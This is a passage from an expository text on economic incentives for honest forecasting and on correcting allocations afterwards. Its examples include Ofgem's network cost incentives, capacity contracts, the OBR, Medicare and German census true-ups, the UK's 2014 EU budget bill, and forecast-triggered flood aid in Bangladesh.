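Suppose that Ofgem's estimate is £100 million and the company privately expects to spend exactly that. If it forecasts £110 million, its allowance rises to £102.5 million and it keeps 55 percent of the spare £2.5 million, or about £1.4 million. The upfront payment is £0.1 million, for a total of £1.5 million. If it forecasts £100 million, it has nothing to keep, but the upfront payment is £1.7 million. Part of Ofgem's published matrix gives the company's total gain or loss, in millions of pounds, for each combination:

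| Company spends | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

In every row, the company does best by forecasting what it will spend. It also does better to spend less, whatever it forecast.

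The companies still forecast too much spending. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), slides for an industry workshop, reported forecasts between 1 and 23 percent above what companies expected to spend, depending on the sector and the type of company. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap may be real savings that the companies found later. In the British Gas case, the companies pointed to £743 million that they had cut from their spending plans between the first and second drafts. But Ofgem was also comparing their costs with one another at the time, so the whole cut can't be attributed to the incentive.

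The table shows one weakness, which is that the penalty for overforecasting is small. A company that expects to spend £100 million loses only about £0.2 million by forecasting £110 million. The gas distribution matrix penalised overforecasting even less. In an example from Ofgem's slides, a company that spends £85 million after forecasting £105 million receives a reward of £12.1 million, compared with £12.4 million for an accurate forecast.

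The other weakness is that Ofgem's estimate partly depended on what the companies told it. Each extra £1 million in the estimate is worth about £0.6 million to the company in the example. If forecasting £110 million raises Ofgem's estimate by even £0.5 million, the company recovers at least what it loses by exaggerating. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) gave this as the most important reason for dropping the incentive for gas networks and electricity transmission. Ofgem also found the incentive complex and often misunderstood.

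Ofgem had considered copying a menu from Ofwat, the water regulator, that let companies keep a larger share of savings the lower they forecast their spending. The arithmetic in Ofgem's slides shows that such a menu rewards low forecasts whether or not the company believes them. A company that spends 90 against an estimate of 100 earns 6.5 if it forecast 80, but only 6 if it correctly forecast 90. A company that spends 110 loses no more if it forecast 80 than if it forecast 100.

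The replacement relies less on what companies say. Ofgem planned to let a company keep 50 percent of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate independently, and 15 percent of savings on other costs. A company with £600 million of costs in the first group and £400 million in the second would keep 36 percent of any saving. Ofgem would also remove poorly justified costs from a company's plan and fine the company 10 percent of the amount removed. Two network companies objected that the scheme would weaken the incentive to save in the areas where costs are hardest to predict.

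In its December 2025 decisions, Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies had requested, nearly the same share as the 84 percent it allowed in the previous round, according to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. We can't tell from this gap whether companies pad their plans or Ofgem is too strict.

### When an honest forecast tightens the next target

Weitzman's calculation covers one period. Over several periods, planners tend to use this year's result to set next year's target, so a manager who does well can expect a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

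Suppose planners offer a factory a bonus of 24 for a target of 80, and β is 0.3. The manager knows the factory can produce 100, but the extra effort for the last 20 units is as unwelcome as losing 2 of the bonus. Promising and delivering 100 raises the bonus to 30, which is worth 28 after subtracting the effort. If planners then make 100 the new target for the same bonus of 24, the manager is left with 22 in every later year. Over five years this adds up to 116, while a manager who kept quiet and produced 80 each year would get 120.

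Weitzman thought that the Soviet reform made this problem less acute, because planners were supposed to fix the coefficients and tentative targets for a whole five-year plan. He set aside the mathematics for several periods as "very messy", and Snowberger made a start on it with a two-period version in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977). In lecture slides at the Athens University of Economics and Business, Grigoriadis attributes the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect. He gives no data there, so this explanation is plausible but thinly supported.

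Ofgem's replacement scheme is exposed to the same problem. Ofgem accepts companies' actual spending in the previous period as evidence for an independent cost estimate, so a company that saves money now may receive a smaller allowance later. Ofgem tried to offset this by paying companies upfront for revealing savings in their plans.

A regulator can also damage trust by changing terms in the companies' favour. After the electricity companies had submitted their plans for 2015 to 2023, Ofgem lowered its estimates of what they needed. This would have left the ten companies still under review with no upfront rewards and about £290 million in total penalties, but Ofgem moved the whole scale up, which cut the penalties to £3 million. British Gas, a supplier that pays network charges, appealed, arguing that a change after the deadline could not improve plans that had already been submitted.

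Moving every payment by the same amount doesn't change which forecast pays a company most, so the argument was about how companies would forecast in the next round. Ofgem said that companies would stop trusting the scheme if good forecasts went unrewarded. British Gas said that companies would come to expect a rescue when their forecasts were bad. The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that Ofgem could adjust the scale, but found that it had gone too far. Ofgem's method implied that about four companies should fall in the range for a reward, but six did. The ruling cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million over eight years.

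The usual defence against the ratchet is to fix the terms for long enough that today's report can't change them. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, studied a planner who repeatedly allocates a resource such as computing time and adjusts its internal price after every round. Users soon learn to inflate or hide their demand to move the next price. Their mechanism freezes prices for several rounds, charges users for what they receive and tests them at random. Prices then adapt more slowly, but the planner recovers most of the resulting loss by predicting demand, which is easier once users report honestly.

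### Making the forecaster buy the commitment

A supplier can ask the forecaster to pay for what it says it will need, rather than score the forecast. Özer and Wei (2006), in *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information*, analyse a supplier that must build capacity before a better-informed manufacturer places its order. They develop two contracts, capacity reservation and advance purchase.

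Suppose a manufacturer buys parts for £2 million each and makes £3 million from each one it can use. Its prospects are either weak, with demand equally likely to be 20 or 80 units, or strong, with demand equally likely to be 80 or 140. Only the manufacturer knows which. If forecasts are free, a manufacturer with weak prospects will claim they are strong, because that guarantees it all the parts it could want.

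Under a capacity reservation, the manufacturer pays a fee, for example £0.6 million, for each unit of capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses the unit. The weak manufacturer is sure to use 20 units and has a 50 percent chance of using the next 60. Each of those 60 would earn it £0.5 million on average, less than the fee, so it reserves 20. By the same reasoning, the strong manufacturer reserves 80. The supplier can tell them apart from their reservations alone.

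Under an advance purchase, the manufacturer places a firm order before the supplier builds. A manufacturer with strong prospects can safely order 80 parts because it is certain to use them. One with weak prospects that ordered 80 would lose £100 million if demand was 20 and make £80 million if demand was 80, an average loss of £10 million. An early order for 80 is therefore good evidence of strong prospects, so the supplier can build more than 80. Özer and Wei also show that combining advance purchase with a payback agreement, under which the manufacturer compensates the supplier for unused capacity, can lead the supplier to build the capacity that is best for the two firms combined.

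In other contracts, the forecast binds both sides. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* studies one in which the supplier promises a quantity based on the customer's forecast, and the customer's minimum order depends on both the forecast and the promised quantity. Minimum charges for data centres in Ohio apply the same principle to electricity.

These contracts depend on the forecaster being able to pay. Suppose the weak manufacturer has no other assets and owes its reservation fees only at the end. If it reserves 80 units and demand is 20, it earns £20 million, owes £48 million and goes bankrupt, leaving the supplier £28 million short. If demand is 80, it keeps £32 million. Its average gain is £16 million, twice the £8 million it would get by honestly reserving 20. Exaggerating is profitable again because of limited liability, the rule that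 owners can't lose more than they have put in.

A supplier can prevent this by collecting the fee in advance or demanding collateral, but then a manufacturer that has strong prospects and no £48 million to spare must reserve less than it needs. A rich competitor with a worse forecast gets the capacity instead. The supplier can't tell whether a small reservation reflects weak prospects or a lack of cash, so the contract no longer reveals the forecast. Lower deposits for small customers would help them but bring back some of the exaggeration. The problem is worse for hospitals, charities and poor countries, whose needs may have little to do with what they can pay.

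### How far people tell the truth without a contract

Contracts are expensive to write and enforce, so it matters how unreliable forecasts are without them. Özer, Zheng and Chen tested this in a laboratory for *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011). One participant played a manufacturer who saw a private demand forecast and sent a report to another participant, who played the supplier. The report was free and non-binding, and the supplier could not check it. The supplier then decided how much capacity to build. The manufacturer gained from extra capacity, but the supplier paid for it.

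In experiments by Özer and colleagues, manufacturers inflated their forecasts, but those with better prospects still tended to report higher figures. Suppliers discounted the reports but built more capacity after higher ones. This happened even when participants had no chance to build a reputation. Standard game theory predicts that the reports will be worthless if both sides care only about money, because the manufacturer will say whatever gets the most capacity built and the supplier, knowing this, will ignore it. Özer and colleagues attribute the participants' behavior to a level of trust between complete faith and none.

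The finding supports using informal forecasts when the stakes are modest and the same people will meet again. It is weaker evidence about an industry like chipmaking, where buyers have much more to lose. Laboratory participants also play for small sums and don't answer to a board that would notice how much money honest forecasts cost the company.

### Sharing without charging

A charity that gives away medical supplies can't sell reservations to the people who need them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment in three weeks and had to rely on what health facilities said they needed. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) models this situation. In the model, a planner with a fixed stock visits recipients one after another,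 hears a request from each and must decide immediately how much to give, without knowing how much later recipients will need.

Each recipient wants as much as it needs and finds any surplus a nuisance. Salamat and colleagues prove that a rule keeps requests honest only if it amounts to offering a fixed menu of quantities and giving each recipient the one it prefers. Suppose the menu is 20 or 50 boxes, and a surplus box bothers a clinic half as much as a missing one. A clinic that needs fewer than 30 boxes then prefers 20, and one that needs more than 30 prefers 50. A clinic can't do better by misstating its need, because an honest request already gets it the quantity it prefers.

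The simplest menu contains every quantity up to a cap. With a cap of 40, clinics that need 30, 60 and 90 boxes receive 30, 40 and 40. With two recipients, a cap is the best rule that keeps requests honest, provided the recipients mind surplus little enough. When large needs are at least as likely as small ones, this holds as long as they consider a surplus box no worse than a missing one. If they mind surplus more than that, a menu that skips some quantities may do better. In the simulations, the planner lost much less by keeping requests honest than by ignoring exaggeration.

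As with uniform allocation, those with the greatest need face the largest shortfall. The clinic that needs 90 boxes gets the same 40 as the one that needs 60. The planner can do better only with evidence that clinics can't easily fake, such as their number of beds.

When the same people share something repeatedly, the planner can reduce their future allocations instead of charging them money. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) studies a rule for shared computers that evens out each user's total over time. Suppose two teams share 100 processors a day. On Monday, team A needs 30 and team B needs 100, and on Tuesday both need 100. The rule gives A 30 and B 70 on Monday, then A 70 and B 30 on Tuesday, so each team's two-day total is 100.

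| Team A asks on Monday for | A gets Monday | A gets Tuesday | A can use in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (honest) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 50 (inflated) | 50, of which 20 idle | 50 | 80 |

Team A loses 20 processor-days by exaggerating, because its idle processor-days count against it on Tuesday. Fikioris and colleagues prove that users never gain by over-reporting under this rule when there is one resource to share. Users can sometimes gain by asking for too little now to get priority later, but never by more than half, and they would need to know everyone's future demands. The rule gives no such protection when users come only once, as in public computing programmes that award time for a single project.

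### Independent forecasters

Another approach is to give the forecasting to people who don't gain from the forecast. In the UK, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the official economic and public finance forecasts since 2010, when it took over from the Treasury. The chancellor appoints the OBR's three senior members, but a parliamentary committee can veto the appointments. Eurozone budget forecasts were less biased where a body like the OBR supplied them.

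Independence removes a motive for biasing forecasts, but forecasters can still be wrong in one direction for years. Through most of the 2010s, the OBR expected productivity growth to return to roughly its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, but it did not. The OBR cut its forecast sharply in 2017 and again in November 2025. Such errors are hard to blame on politics, since the OBR had nothing to gain from them. They resemble those of the Danish road planners who held on to an outdated trend.

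The government can still influence the forecasts through the assumptions it supplies. The OBR must base its forecasts on stated policy, much as the Congressional Budget Office must assume current law. For years after 2011, official plans had fuel duty rising with inflation, but chancellors cancelled the rise each year. The forecasts therefore included tax revenue that few people expected the government to collect.

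In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Government bond prices fell so fast that the Bank of England had to step in. The fall suggests that investors value the independent forecast, although they were also reacting to the borrowing. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that lets the OBR assess large tax and spending measures even if the government hasn't asked it to.

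Rare events make the OBR's record hard to judge. In March 2020, it forecast borrowing of about £55 billion for the coming financial year, but the pandemic pushed the figure above £300 billion. That miss is almost no evidence of the OBR's skill or lack of it, and there have been too few shocks of that size in more than a decade of forecasts to judge whether it gives them enough weight.

An independent body can't see everything the interested parties know. The Office for Budget Responsibility can draw on tax records, but a consultant who forecasts data-centre demand for a grid operator can't see which projects a developer privately expects to abandon. The developer has the strongest reason not to say. A deposit can still reveal this information, provided the developer can afford it and would lose it by abandoning the project.

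## Correcting an allocation after the outcome is known

Even an honest forecast from an independent body will sometimes be wrong. Once the outcome is known, a government can still use a true-up to move money from the places that received too much to those that received too little. Whoever writes the rule for this has to settle six things:

1. Which later figure counts as the truth, such as the first estimate after the event or the next census.
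2. How long after the event the money moves.
3. Whether to ignore small errors.
4. Whether to take money back as well as pay it out.
5. Whether anyone pays interest.
6. When the books close, so that nobody can reopen the year.

### Two towns with a wrong forecast

Suppose a government has 100 a year to share between towns A and B. It forecasts that they have equal needs, so it pays each 50. A later count shows A should have received 40 and B 60. The government uses the right shares from the second year on and makes any correction for the first year in the third.

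| Rule | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | A, year 3 | B, year 3 | Excess that A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Full correction | 50 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Full correction with 5% interest | 50 | 50 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| Correction of the part beyond 5 points | 50 | 50 | 35 | 65 | 5 |

The government could instead correct the whole error once it passes the 5-point threshold, so A would repay all 10. But then a town that received 5 too much would repay nothing, while one that received 6 too much would repay all 6. A town near the threshold would have good reason to dispute the count.

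Ignoring small errors saves work, but errors that are always in the same direction add up. If the forecast for A is 4 points too high every year for ten years, A keeps 40 extra points.

The government could also pay B its missing 10 without taking anything from A, much as a hold-harmless rule would. Taxpayers would then pay for every error, whichever town it favoured.

A quick correction may rely on a figure that is also wrong. If the first estimate after the event gives A a share of 42, the government can recover 8 early. When the census gives 40, it must either make a second correction or let A keep the extra 2.

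### A correction as a free loan

Now suppose each town forecasts its own share. A knows that its share is 40 but claims 50, and the government corrects the error in full two years later without interest. A has the use of 10 for two years, which saves it about 1 if it would otherwise have borrowed at 5 percent. If A makes the same claim every year, it holds 20 of B's money from the second year on, which saves it 1 a year. If the programme ends before the final corrections, A may never repay the last 20.

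Charging 5 percent interest removes the gain from overclaiming for a town that can borrow at 5 percent, but a town that would pay a bank 8 percent still gains about 0.6 on each 10. The government could charge every town 8 percent, but if it also paid 8 percent to towns that had received too little, a town that can borrow at 5 percent would profit by claiming less than it needs. Charging a higher rate than it pays would discourage both overclaiming and underclaiming, but towns that made honest mistakes would lose money.

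A threshold makes exaggeration even more attractive. If the government ignores errors of up to 5 points, A can claim 45 every year and keep the extra 5 for good. Thresholds are therefore safer when someone other than the recipient makes the forecast.

### Medicare's half-point threshold

Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays skilled nursing facilities a daily rate for looking after patients who have usually just left hospital. Before each fiscal year, the agency that runs Medicare forecasts how much the facilities' costs will rise and raises the rate accordingly. Two years later, it compares the forecast with the actual rise. If they differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, it adds the whole difference to that year's rate increase if the forecast was too low, or subtracts it if the forecast was too high.

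The inflation of 2021 and 2022 led to large corrections. The biggest, 3.6 points, came in fiscal year 2024. The next year's was 1.7 points, according to the American Hospital Association's summary *Skilled Nursing Facility PPS* (2024).

| Fiscal year of the forecast | Actual rise minus forecast, points | Correction, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 2023 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| 2024 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
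| 2025 | −0.2 | none |

The last row gives the latest figure, from HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). Because 0.2 is below the threshold, the facilities keep the extra money. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026) gives the total update for 2027 as 2.4 percent, or about $883 million, so 0.2 points is worth about $74 million a year. The 0.2 points also stay in the rate, because each update starts from the previous year's rate.

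For the same reason, Medicare's correction fixes the rate but doesn't repay facilities for what they lost in the meantime. Suppose the rate is $500 a day and the agency forecasts that costs will rise 2 percent, but they rise 4 percent. The new rate is $510 instead of $520. The facility loses about $10 a day for two years, or $7,300 for a bed that is always full, before the rate is corrected. When the forecast is too high, Medicare overpays for two years and doesn't get the money back.

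The delay cost the facilities most in fiscal year 2023. They were still waiting for the 3.6-point correction, and the new forecast was also 1.7 points too low, so their rates were about 5.3 percent below what accurate forecasts would have given them. At the payment levels in the American Hospital Association's summary, the shortfall was roughly $1.8 billion that year, which the facilities had to cover from reserves, owners or cuts in care.

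The facilities don't make the forecast, so they can't exploit the threshold as town A could, but they could still lose from it over time. If costs rose 0.4 points faster than forecast in each of four years, the rate would end up about 1.6 percent too low, and no single year's error would be large enough to trigger a correction.

### Germany's 2022 census

Germany's 16 states share value-added tax by population. The states with high tax revenue then give up part of their share to the poorer ones. These transfers totalled €20.0 billion in 2025, according to the finance ministry's *Der bundesstaatliche Finanzausgleich im Jahr 2025* (2026). The 2022 census found about 1.4 million fewer people than the official running estimate (Joachim Ragnitz and Alexander Schmid of the ifo economic institute, *Auswirkungen des Zensus 2022 auf die Zahlungen im bundesstaatlichen Finanzausgleich*).

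The German federal government (Bundesregierung (2025)) compared what each state received for 2024 with what it would have received on the old figures:

| State | Correction to population | Change in revenue, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | −3.1% | −452 |
| Bavaria | −1.9% | −257 |
| Hesse | −2.4% | −249 |
| Saarland | +2.0% | +206 |
| Baden-Württemberg | −0.9% | +238 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | −0.9% | +486 |

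North Rhine-Westphalia's population count was revised down by about 171,000, but the state gained €486 million because its correction was smaller than the national average of 1.4 percent. Seven German states lost €1.50 billion and nine gained €1.66 billion. The federal government paid the difference through its grants to poorer states. American states' grants also changed according to how their corrections compared with the national average after the 2000 census.

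The new figures also affected 2022 and 2023, since the final settlements for those years were still open. The states had already spent most of that money. The Bundesregierung therefore proposed a transition in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Finanzausgleichsgesetzes, des Stabilitätsratsgesetzes sowie weiterer Gesetze* (2022), a bill modelled on the rules for the censuses of 1987 and 2011. One-third of the difference between the old and new populations counts for 2022, two-thirds for 2023 and all of it from 2024.

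If the full sums for 2022 and 2023 were about the same as for 2024, Berlin loses roughly €150 million for 2022 and €300 million for 2023, instead of €450 million for each. The phasing saves Berlin about €450 million, which mostly comes from states that would have gained more. The government defended this as a balance between paying states by their true populations and letting them plan their budgets.

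The bill's timing probably made agreement easier. The government introduced it in August 2022, about a year before it expected the new population figures, so no state knew whether it would gain or lose money. A state that knew it would gain €486 million a year would have had a strong reason to oppose a gradual transition.

The law does not correct earlier years, although the running estimate had presumably been drifting from the true population since the 2011 census. Berlin's government put the cost of the 2011 correction at about €470 million a year for some 170,000 people (kleineAnfragen's *Rückzahlungen im Rahmen des Länderfinanzausgleichs*), or about €2,800 per person. In 2024, the figure was about €3,800. If Berlin's overcount of 118,000 people built up steadily over 11 years, then by a rough calculation the city received around €2 billion too much and kept it.

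Reopening the allocations for all the earlier years would have been fairer to the other states, but hard on Berlin. Ragnitz estimates in *Zensus 2011* that the 2011 correction cut Berlin's revenue by 3.2 percent, even without any repayment. Berlin and Hamburg challenged that census in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld it in 2018. A rule that treats the census as correct settles which figure to use, but states can still dispute whether the census is accurate.

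### The EU's bill to Britain in 2014

In October 2014, the European Commission asked the UK to pay about €2.1 billion more towards the EU budget by 1 December. Member countries fund most of the budget in proportion to their gross national income (GNI), the total income of their residents and businesses. The UK had revised its method of measuring GNI, and the new figures showed that between 2002 and 2013 it had underestimated its income relative to other countries.

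The bill was the difference between two sums, as the House of Commons Library's *Debate on impact of the 2016 EU membership referendum on the UK* (2026) explains:

1. The UK owed £2.87 billion for the years in which it had paid too little.
2. Other countries had also revised their income upwards and owed money. EU spending didn't change, so the Commission shared out the whole windfall among the members by their GNI in 2014. The UK's share was £1.24 billion.
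3. That left £1.63 billion to pay, which politicians usually gave as £1.7 billion.

France and Germany were due to receive money. As with census errors, what mattered was how a country's revision compared with everyone else's.

Gross national income (GNI) figures normally become final after four years. But Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, had placed "reservations" on countries' GNI data because it disagreed with how they measured it, and a reservation keeps a year's figures open to revision. Greece's revisions went back to 1995.

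#### The dispute

The prime minister, David Cameron, told MPs that Britain would not pay on 1 December (Full Fact, *Why the UK is being asked to pay £1.7 billion to the EU*, 2014). Mark Bowman, a Treasury official, testified that nobody had expected the Commission to reveal the figures at a meeting on 17 October, which a junior British official attended (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014). The committee found that the Treasury had known since May that revisions could change contributions going back to 1995 (UK Parliament, *Treasury Committee publishes Report on the UK’s EU Budget Contributions*, 2015), so the surprise was partly avoidable.

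In November, the chancellor, George Osborne, said he had halved the bill to £850 million. The reduction came from the rebate the UK had received on its contributions since the 1980s. The committee concluded that EU law already provided for the rebate, so the claim to have won it by negotiation was "not supported by the facts". Osborne replied that the Commission hadn't mentioned the rebate when it presented the bill, and that he would have announced it at once if he had known.

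His second argument shows only that he was uncertain about the law. The committee did find one possible legal doubt, because a supporting document seemed to require rebate adjustments going back only four years. The government published no breakdown of the £850 million, so outsiders cannot tell whether negotiation added anything for the years before 2010. The final cost was close to Osborne's figure. *How much extra did the UK have to pay the EU?*, a post by the Conservative MP Redwood, gives the official forecast as £0.9 billion after refunds and the rebate.

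#### The deferral and the new rules

The committee did credit Osborne with winning a delay. Seven member states, including the UK, paid nothing in December 2014. The Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote on EU law, then changed the rules in *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 1377/2014* (2014). A country can now ask to pay by the following September if its bill exceeds two months' worth of its VAT- and GNI-based contributions, or if all the members' bills together exceed half a month's worth of theirs. It pays interest only if it misses the dates it has agreed to.

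Without the change, the UK would have owed interest from 1 December at 2 percentage points above the base rate, rising by a quarter of a point for each month of delay. It owed no interest for the twelve years of underpayment. Assuming equal yearly underpayments totalling £1.63 billion and a borrowing rate of 3 percent, this interest-free credit was worth roughly £350 million before the rebate. Nothing suggests that Britain understated its income on purpose, but a government that did so would have received the same credit.

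The EU's Court of Auditors warned that the deferral did not address the uncertainty in national budgets and might make the system more complex (European Parliament's *System of the European Communities' own resources* (2014)). The European Parliament objected that letting countries choose when to pay set a precedent that could damage the credibility of the EU budget. The objection has some force, because some countries that owed money refused to pay on time, and the Council changed the law to let them pay late, with effect from the day before the money was due. Countries that had overpaid for years had no comparable way to speed up their refunds.

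The European Parliament's *Methods and procedure for making available the traditional, VAT and GNI-based own* summarises a second reform, made in 2016. The reform allows changes to a year's GNI until 30 November of the fourth year afterwards, so that Eurostat has enough time to check the data. It also gives countries more time between the bill and the payment.

The reform raised the starting surcharge for late payment from 2 to 2.5 points but capped the total at 16 points a year, which a late payer reaches after four and a half years. Under the old formula, a payment twelve years late would have carried a surcharge of 38 points.

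### When a correction is worth making

Correcting an error is fairer than leaving it alone, but the people who pay for the correction may not be the people who gained from the error. Someone who moved to Britain in 2014 helped to pay that year's bill for earlier years, while someone who left in 2010 paid nothing towards it. The fairness argument weakens as the delay grows, which is a good reason to stop making corrections after a few years.

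Correction also reduces the reward for exaggerating, an argument that is strongest where recipients supply their own forecasts. Claiming 50 instead of 40 earns town A 10 if it keeps whatever it wins, but about 1 under a full correction without interest. For this to work, the government must be able to observe the true figure later and collect the money, and the 2014 dispute shows that even a wealthy debtor may refuse to pay on time.

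A correction that arrives without warning can disrupt the budget of whoever has to repay. In the example, A's income in the third year falls by a quarter, from 40 to 30. The government can spread the repayment over several years, but B then waits longer for its money. It could also hold back 20 of the 100 at the start, pay each town 40 and give the rest to B after the count. A would then have nothing to repay, but B, already short in the first year, would have even less money that year.

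Economists also worry that correction weakens people's incentive to get forecasts right. Without correction, B would spend up to 10 to prove the forecast wrong before the government pays. If it expects a full refund in two years without interest, it would spend only about 1, the cost of waiting. The reduced spending isn't entirely a loss, because some of the 10 might have gone on lawyers, but some might have paid for better data that would also improve later forecasts. We can't tell how large this effect is from Medicare's or Germany's corrections, because the people who make those forecasts neither gain nor lose from the errors. The effect matters more for a company that forecasts its own costs and recovers whatever it spends.

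A later payment can't provide a service that people needed earlier. Suppose B closes a clinic in the first year because it is 10 short. B can use the money it receives in the third year to reopen the clinic, but the patients who went without care will still have missed their treatment. If timely treatment was worth 30 to them, the correction makes up B's shortfall but leaves most of the harm in place.

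B could avoid this by borrowing 10 in the first year and repaying the loan from the correction. It would need to notice the error early, find a willing lender and trust the government to pay the correction with enough interest to cover the interest on the loan. A German state can usually do all of that, but a poor town or a nursing home close to bankruptcy often can't.

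## Aid and insurance released by a forecast

Some aid agencies pay before a flood arrives, because a family whose rice store has flooded can't wait two years for a correction. The agencies fix a trigger in advance, the level of a forecast or measurement at which they release money, so that nobody has to argue about when to pay while the river is rising.

The Red Cross calls its version forecast-based financing. The partners agree beforehand on the threshold, the money and each partner's duties (German Red Cross, *What is Forecast-based Financing?*). The United Nations calls the same approach anticipatory action. Its Central Emergency Response Fund, which governments finance, provided about half of the world's pre-arranged money for anticipatory action in 2024, according to CERF (2025).

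Index insurance also relies on a trigger. It pays when an index, such as one calculated from rainfall, crosses a set level, and nobody has to inspect the damage. The index usually measures what has already happened, so payment tends to come later than forecast-based aid.

### From a river forecast to cash in Bangladesh

The UN set up a scheme for floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna river in 2020. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes how it worked that year:

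1. Before the monsoon, the UN fund approved the agencies' projects and agreed how much each would receive.
2. A global flood model forecast the river's flow up to ten days ahead. The readiness trigger was a chance of more than 50 percent that the flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, which happens about once in five years.
3. The model crossed that level on 4 July, and the fund released the money within four hours. The agencies began to prepare.
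4. Bangladesh's own forecasting centre predicted the water level five days ahead. The action trigger was a forecast of 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.
5. The agencies delivered the aid. More than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening.

The 0.85-metre trigger allows for forecast error. Water reaches the floors of houses at about 1 metre above the danger level, and people then have to leave. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so a trigger at exactly 1 metre would miss some of those floods.

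The scheme ran again in 2024. The fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alert on 4 July, according to Alhassan. Households in one part of the programme received 5,000 taka (about $41) by mobile phone, starting two days before the flood peaked.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the forecast probability of a flood is p, and an agency can spend C on early aid that would avoid losses of L if the flood comes.

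1. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes.
2. Acting avoids a loss of L with probability p, so it saves p × L on average.
3. The agency should act if p × L is greater than C, which means if p is greater than C/L.

If acting costs $1 million (C) and avoids a $4 million loss (L) when a flood comes, the threshold for acting is a 25 percent chance of flood. An agency that acts on four forecasts of exactly 25 percent spends $4 million and avoids one $4 million loss on average, so it breaks even although three of the four actions were in vain. This rule determines whether to act, while the newsvendor rule balances the same two kinds of error to determine how much to commit.

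L is the loss the aid would avoid, which is usually much less than the damage the flood would do. If the agency mistakenly set L to the full damage, say $20 million, its threshold would fall to 5 percent, and it would spend $20 million on twenty alarms to avoid $4 million of losses.

The 25 percent threshold also applies only if the alternative is no aid. Most agencies would help after the flood, which avoids paying for floods that never come. Suppose $1 million of aid avoids $4 million of losses if it arrives early and $3 million if it arrives late. If the probability of a flood is p, acting early is worth 4p − 1 on average, in millions of dollars, and waiting is worth 2p, so acting early is better only if p is above 50 percent.

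Cash is useful even to a family that stays dry. If unflooded families get $500,000 of benefit from the $1 million, the flood probability above which giving aid is better than giving none falls from 25 to about 14 percent. Sandbags and evacuations have no such value after a false alarm.

### False alarms and missed events

A trigger gives a false alarm when it fires and no event follows, and it misses an event when one occurs and it hasn't fired. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

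Suppose an agency has forecasts for 100 monsoon seasons. The chance of a severe flood is 5 percent in 60 of them, 20 percent in 20, 50 percent in 10 and 80 percent in 10. If the forecasts are accurate, 20 floods will come. With C at $1 million and L at $4 million, the results depend on the threshold:

| Act if the chance is at least | Times acted | False alarms | Missed floods | Losses avoided minus cost |
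|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 12 | $22 million |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 7 | $32 million |
| 20% | 40 | 23 | 3 | $28 million |
| 5% | 100 | 80 | none | −$20 million |

The agency does best in the second row, where it acts on every forecast above 25 percent and on none below. Only 7 of its 20 alarms are false, because most of the alarms come from forecasts well above the threshold. An agency that acts in vain three times in four is therefore probably acting on some forecasts it should ignore, or trusting forecasts that overstate the risk. If early aid avoided $8 million instead of $4 million, the threshold would be 12.5 percent and the third row would be best.

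Hassan checked how Bangladesh's two triggers would have behaved since 1987. The readiness trigger would have fired in five years, but the water went on to reach the action level in only two of them. The trigger would also have missed three of the five floods that reached that level. Ten or so events are too few to give a reliable error rate. The check compares the two triggers with each other, so it doesn't show how often the five-day forecast itself is wrong.

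A false readiness alarm costs little if agencies spend only a small part of the money on readiness. The Red Cross's flood plan for Bangladesh, summarized in IFRC's *Bangladesh*, sets aside 15,059 Swiss francs for readiness and 234,803 for the aid itself, which the Red Cross releases only when a later trigger is met. Readiness is about 6 percent of the total, so it makes sense to start it on a much weaker forecast than the aid requires.

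Agencies can also prepare for missed events. The UN's cyclone plan for Bangladesh has a backup trigger based on observed damage, which lets the agencies spend all the money if a storm stays below the forecast triggers but still does severe harm (ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory Action Framework*, 2025). Timing can also cause a miss. In November 2024, the readiness trigger for the Philippines fired before Typhoon Man-yi, but the action trigger did not fire in time to leave the 72 hours the agencies needed (Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*).

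### Malawi's drought insurance

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells drought insurance to governments. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses rainfall to estimate how many people a drought has affected. According to African Risk Capacity, each government adapts the model to its own country, simulates past and future losses, and chooses how much cover to buy.

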